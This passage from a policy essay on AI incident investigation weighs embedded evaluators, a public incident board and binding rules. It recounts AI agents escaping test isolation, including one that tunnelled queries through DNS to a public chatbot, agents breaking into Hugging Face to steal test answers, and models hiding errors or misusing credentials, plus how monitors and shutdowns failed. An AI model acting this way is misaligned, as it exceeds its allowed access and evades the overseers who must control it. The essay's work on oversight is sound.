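AI companies already give some outsiders access, though no law requires it. Johnson notes that the companies control the scope, terms and time frames of this work, as OpenAI did in METR's July inquiry. In the fall of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI offered more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR and three other organizations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

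| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Markey's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to let them in | Anthropic | OpenAI | Congress |
| Who sets the scope | Broad access, on terms Anthropic accepted | Each assessor and OpenAI, by agreement | The board, within the law |
| Who can remove material from a report | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | No company power reported |
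| Can they compel evidence? | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily access, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners.

The best argument for contracts is that they are already in use. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic when Markey's bill had not become law. People who are there every day can also notice trouble before it causes harm. Someone with broad access to OpenAI in June might have asked why agents were using an unauthorized message board, while a public incident board would have arrived only after the attack. Evaluators who know a company's systems may also be able to search its logs for missed incidents like the Australian breach, if their agreement allows it.

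Reports by investigators who rely on a developer's agreement are less dependable as a public record. A redaction that looks narrow to a company can remove the evidence readers need most, as happened with METR's November assessment of Anthropic. A developer can also offer less next time or refuse to sign an agreement, and the companies that most need an outside investigation may be the least likely to invite one. A public board would be slower to start and might spend years in court over its powers, but it could investigate those companies on the same terms as the others.

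On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. It would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs's office. By early December the proposal was a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

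Companies could not turn these evaluators away or choose what they examined. But the evaluators would serve a system that can impose penalties, so they might concentrate on violations. Congress separated the CSB from EPA and OSHA because of that habit.

Congress could keep private evaluators and also create a board. The evaluators would watch for problems day to day, and after a serious incident the board could order them to hand over what they had seen, including anything the developer had redacted. The law would need to bar developers from using confidentiality agreements to stop evaluators from answering the board. Some developers might then give evaluators less access, so Congress would also have to set a minimum.

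## Would AI developers act on the recommendations?

An AI incident board modeled on the CSB could not order a developer to change anything, so its value would depend on whether developers took its advice. Six conditions seem to have helped the CSB's recommendations or could have given them more force, but most hold only partly for AI.

| Condition | Its role in chemical safety | Does it hold for AI in December 2026? |
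|---|---|---|
| An established standards body | NFPA and API wrote advice into industry standards | Partly |
| A regulator that can turn advice into rules | California made much of the CSB's refinery advice binding | Not at the federal level |
| Insurers | They can charge more or refuse cover, though their effect on CSB cases is unclear | Weakly, and many are withdrawing |
| Exposed workers with unions | The Steelworkers took part in revising the fatigue standard | Mostly not |
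| A stable technology | Guidance on trailers stays useful for decades | Not for models, but largely for the computer systems around them |
| A shared interest in avoiding the next accident | Companies defended the CSB because they learned from its reports | Yes, but competition works against it |

### Standards, regulators and insurers

The federal government's main center for AI standards is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) points out that NIST builds consensus standards and does not regulate. Developers also have ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites. But ISO 42001 is too general to specify how to isolate a model during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the Hugging Face break-in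 shows why the whole industry needs stronger standards. A board could ask a standards body to write such a standard, but the board would have less existing work to build on than the CSB did with NFPA and API.

The lack of a federal AI regulator may matter less than it seems, since regulators were less likely than any other recipients to follow the CSB's recommendations. But OSHA could at least use an industry standard to cite a company that ignored it. Johnson reports that the main federal hacking law requires intent, which may make it hard to apply to AI incidents, because in many of the 2026 cases nobody had asked the agent to break in.

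State law offers a partial substitute. OpenAI published its governance framework in response to a California law that makes developers disclose how they manage risk, according to CIO Dive. A board could ask a developer to add a safeguard to its published framework. If the developer added the safeguard but didn't implement it, the state could accuse the developer of misleading the public, as California already accuses OpenAI of doing.

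An insurer that has excluded AI from a policy has little reason to ask whether the customer followed a board's advice. Such exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants policymakers to help build a proper AI insurance market.

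Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). A developer without insurance has to pay for more of the damage itself, which gives it an incentive to be careful. But it can't lose more than it owns, so the incentive stops growing once the possible damage is large enough to bankrupt it.

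### Workers, changing models and common interests

Refinery workers are among the people in most danger if managers ignore safety advice, and their union can send someone to the committee that writes the standard. The AI break-ins of 2026 mostly harmed outsiders, such as Hugging Face and an Australian government agency. AI developers' employees know more than these outsiders but face less danger, and the three dismissals at OpenAI may have made them more cautious.

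OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles any disagreement, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is useful, but the company still decides what to publish. When an AI incident board asks for a new standard, it could name companies hacked by AI agents as participants, as the CSB named the Steelworkers.

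The technology is also changing quickly. At the House hearing on December 2, Representative Eric Burlison doubted the value of a rule that takes two or three years to develop, because the technology "will probably look entirely different by the time it goes into effect." He was talking about regulation, but advice on training a particular model could become outdated just as easily.

Advice on the systems around a model should last longer. At the same hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, blamed the break-ins on decisions by the people who designed the isolated test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the tests. Developers will still need to isolate networks, limit permissions and keep logs after today's models are obsolete.

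Developers share an interest in avoiding the next incident. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organizations' systems during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. A May 2026 METR report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reports. Each of these companies could expect a report about another to describe some of its own problems. It is encouraging that Anthropic searched old transcripts for failures that nobody had yet noticed.

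### What OpenAI did without a board

OpenAI made large changes within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

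By August 18, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning, and to all tests involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checks. If OpenAI had wanted only good publicity, it could have chosen measures that took less time and computing power.

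These measures did not prevent another escape. On September 20, an OpenAI research model had to identify the author of a blog post while isolated from the internet. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the model's search tool kept returning irrelevant material, so the model looked for another route. It found it could send questions to a public chatbot through the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into network addresses. The model tested the connection by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

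OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone was looking into it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and staff were unsure whether to step in. They stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

Before the experiment, OpenAI wrote a safety case, an argument with evidence for why the experiment could go ahead safely. In it, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was wrong, and the second was only partly right, because the logs contained other internet requests that the monitor had not treated seriously enough. OpenAI also had a detector for suspicious DNS traffic, but had set it to ignore this environment. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, added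 two independent blocks to the DNS route and abandoned the training run involved.

OpenAI describes these changes together in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. It now reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access and has its strongest models try to break out, as 日本時事新聞 reports. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the job is supposed to stop automatically. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

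The 35-second figure isn't directly comparable with the two-and-a-half-hour delay in September. It counts from when a person or an automatic system decides to stop the job, and most of the September delay came before that decision. OpenAI's August rules already required staff to pause a job if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If the September alert had that priority, the model ran for about two hours longer than the rules allowed, and an investigator would want to know why.

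Outsiders can't check most of OpenAI's new safeguards. They can't see whether every training run is offline, how often models break out during tests, or who approves restarting a paused run. They also can't judge whether the safety cases are convincing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and offers only initial guidelines.

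The July inquiry by Wijk and colleagues excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The four organizations that OpenAI invited in November may be able to check some of them, within the scope each has agreed. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that OpenAI has also disclosed six more incidents, in which models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online. The new disclosures could mean that OpenAI's models are misbehaving more often or that its monitors are catching more of what they do.

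### What a public report could have added

A board would have helped little with OpenAI's first repairs, because the company was restricting its models before investigators could have learned much. The board could have done more for developers that had not had the same accident. The following recommendations are examples of what it might have asked for.

| Recipient | Possible recommendation | Evidence |
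|---|---|---|
| Each frontier developer | Check whether isolated agents can leave messages in shared software storage | OpenAI's agents used such a system as a message board |
| Each frontier developer | Test alarms in every training environment | OpenAI's DNS detector ignored the one that mattered |
| The creators of ExploitGym | Identify tasks that models can't solve in the intended way | Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat |
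| A standards body | Specify when staff must stop an escaped agent | OpenAI's staff were unsure in September |

The third recommendation would need more investigation. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, while OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 22 percent of the tasks. Models may have solved some of the impossible tasks in unintended ways. A board could examine the tasks and publish a list of the impossible ones for everyone who uses the test.

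Rival developers can already learn many of these lessons from OpenAI's publications, but they don't have to tell anyone whether they have checked their own systems. A board could ask each company separately and publish the answers. It could also report on the subjects OpenAI kept out of the July inquiry. One commenter on the LessWrong version of that inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary.

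OpenAI might have finished half of the changes before the board voted, so a better test of the board's influence would be whether developers that had no incident also made them.

### Would the advice arrive in time?

Suppose an incident happens on day 0 and developers release a major new model every 120 days, with the next due on day 60. The 120-day interval is an assumption, but releases come quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public in August 2026, and on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out the safeguards for releasing a more capable model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the week before November 12, according to *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

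Suppose also that the board takes 365 days to publish a full report, which is the CSB's recent pace. It could publish interim findings after seven weeks, as the CSB did at Clairton, and urgent recommendations after about four months. Assume a developer needs 45 days to change how it trains or tests a model, but a week for a simple fix such as closing a network route.

| What the board publishes | Publication | Change complete | New models released before the change |
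|---|---|---|---|
| A full report only | Day 365 | Day 410 | 3 (days 60, 180 and 300) |
| Urgent recommendations | Day 120 | Day 165 | 1 (day 60) |
| Interim findings that allow a simple fix | Day 49 | Day 56 | 0 |

If the incident is equally likely to happen at any point between two releases, the average number of models released too soon is the total delay divided by the release interval. That is 410 ÷ 120 ≈ 3.4 for the full report and 165 ÷ 120 ≈ 1.4 for urgent recommendations. Both averages would double if developers released a model every 60 days.

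Publishing interim findings after seven weeks seems realistic for an AI investigation. Wijk and colleagues published their findings 44 days after the end of the period they studied, having spent only six days on site. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A public board would also have more procedures to follow than METR.

Early advice is also more likely to be wrong. According to first reports, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. A board responding urgently might have recommended hiding the solutions better, which would not have addressed the agents' main motive. A board could limit its early recommendations to steps that make sense whatever the cause, such as preserving logs and closing a known escape route.

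The full report could still be useful after three new models had come out. The CSB's most important findings about BP concerned budgets, staffing and the board of directors, and none of them applied only to the unit startup it investigated. A report on why OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 would stay relevant as long as people there made decisions the same way.

### When following advice means falling behind

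Competition could make developers refuse the advice that matters most. They will probably agree to close an unused network route, because this takes little effort, but a recommendation to delay a model for two months is much harder to accept. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors.

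Suppose two developers would each accept a two-month delay if the other did too. A board recommends the delay to both, but neither knows what the other will do. A developer that waits alone may lose customers and researchers, so both could refuse advice that both consider sensible. A binding rule would solve this by applying to both.

Anthropic's latest promise fits this argument. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes him calling this "much shorter than the 60+ day period" that he proposes elsewhere in his post as a legal requirement for all frontier developers. Acting alone, Anthropic accepted less than a quarter of the delay he thinks the law should impose on everyone.

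OpenAI's pauses are evidence that developers would act despite competition, because it stopped valuable work without knowing that its competitors would do the same. But it did so after its own agents had embarrassed it in public, which doesn't show that it would stop for a month because of an accident at Google. Chemical companies compete too, but moving a contractor's trailer doesn't usually let a rival launch a better product first, as pausing AI work could.

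### Should the recommendations be binding?

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a government agency the power to make its recommendations compulsory. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case" explaining why the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to the agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

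The agency could then examine the model and the company's records to find the root cause. Under what Ortega calls a "security-strengthening authority", it could require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards, including those that had no incident. In his example, an attacker uses an AI model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The agency finds that the attacker got past the model's safety filter in a new way. It orders the developer, and any others that had not considered this kind of attack, to include it in their national security cases.

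Ortega's definition of an incident is clearer than most, and it doesn't require anyone to have suffered harm. OpenAI's September escape would fit it, because it disproved an assumption in the company's safety case. But the proposal covers only models the public can use, so it would exclude the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Ortega suggests the same approach could cover models used inside companies. He acknowledges that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, and suggests the agency could review each document before release.

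His examples from other industries give mixed support for combining investigation and rulemaking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does both, but in aviation the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes the rules. A regulator with binding power can still be slow. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the commission began a research program that led to new fire rules in 1980. A developer releasing a model every four months would release 15 in those five years.

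Supporters of a purely advisory board reply that binding powers would make companies less candid and investigators less independent. The evidence on candor is thin, although OpenAI seems to have shown METR and Redwood Research much more than it showed California. The argument about independence is stronger. If the agency ordered every developer to install a certain filter and a model later escaped through it, the agency would have to investigate its own order. Congress tried to avoid this conflict when it separated the CSB from EPA and OSHA. Companies would also have more reason to challenge the agency's findings in court, as Transocean challenged the CSB's subpoenas.

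Congress could instead require developers only to answer each recommendation in public, perhaps within 30 days. EPA and the Labor Department get 180 days, but that would be too long for AI developers because it is one and a half times the assumed interval between models. Public answers would let each developer see what its rivals had promised, which could make a costly change easier to accept. The board could use subpoenas to check whether developers had kept their promises.

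Even if AI developers had to answer the board's recommendations, they could all refuse to follow them. OSHA answered the CSB's recommendations on combustible dust for years without producing a rule, and an AI company could plausibly excuse itself by saying that its competitors weren't acting either. Some recommendations would therefore need a separate regulator that could make them binding on all developers at once. The regulator could issue a temporary order after a serious incident and then write a permanent rule, and the board would remain free to criticize both.

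Creating a regulator doesn't guarantee that it will act, as the CSB found with OSHA. An AI regulator might face less resistance from industry, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for government requirements. Their support will be easier to judge when a specific rule would delay one of their own models.
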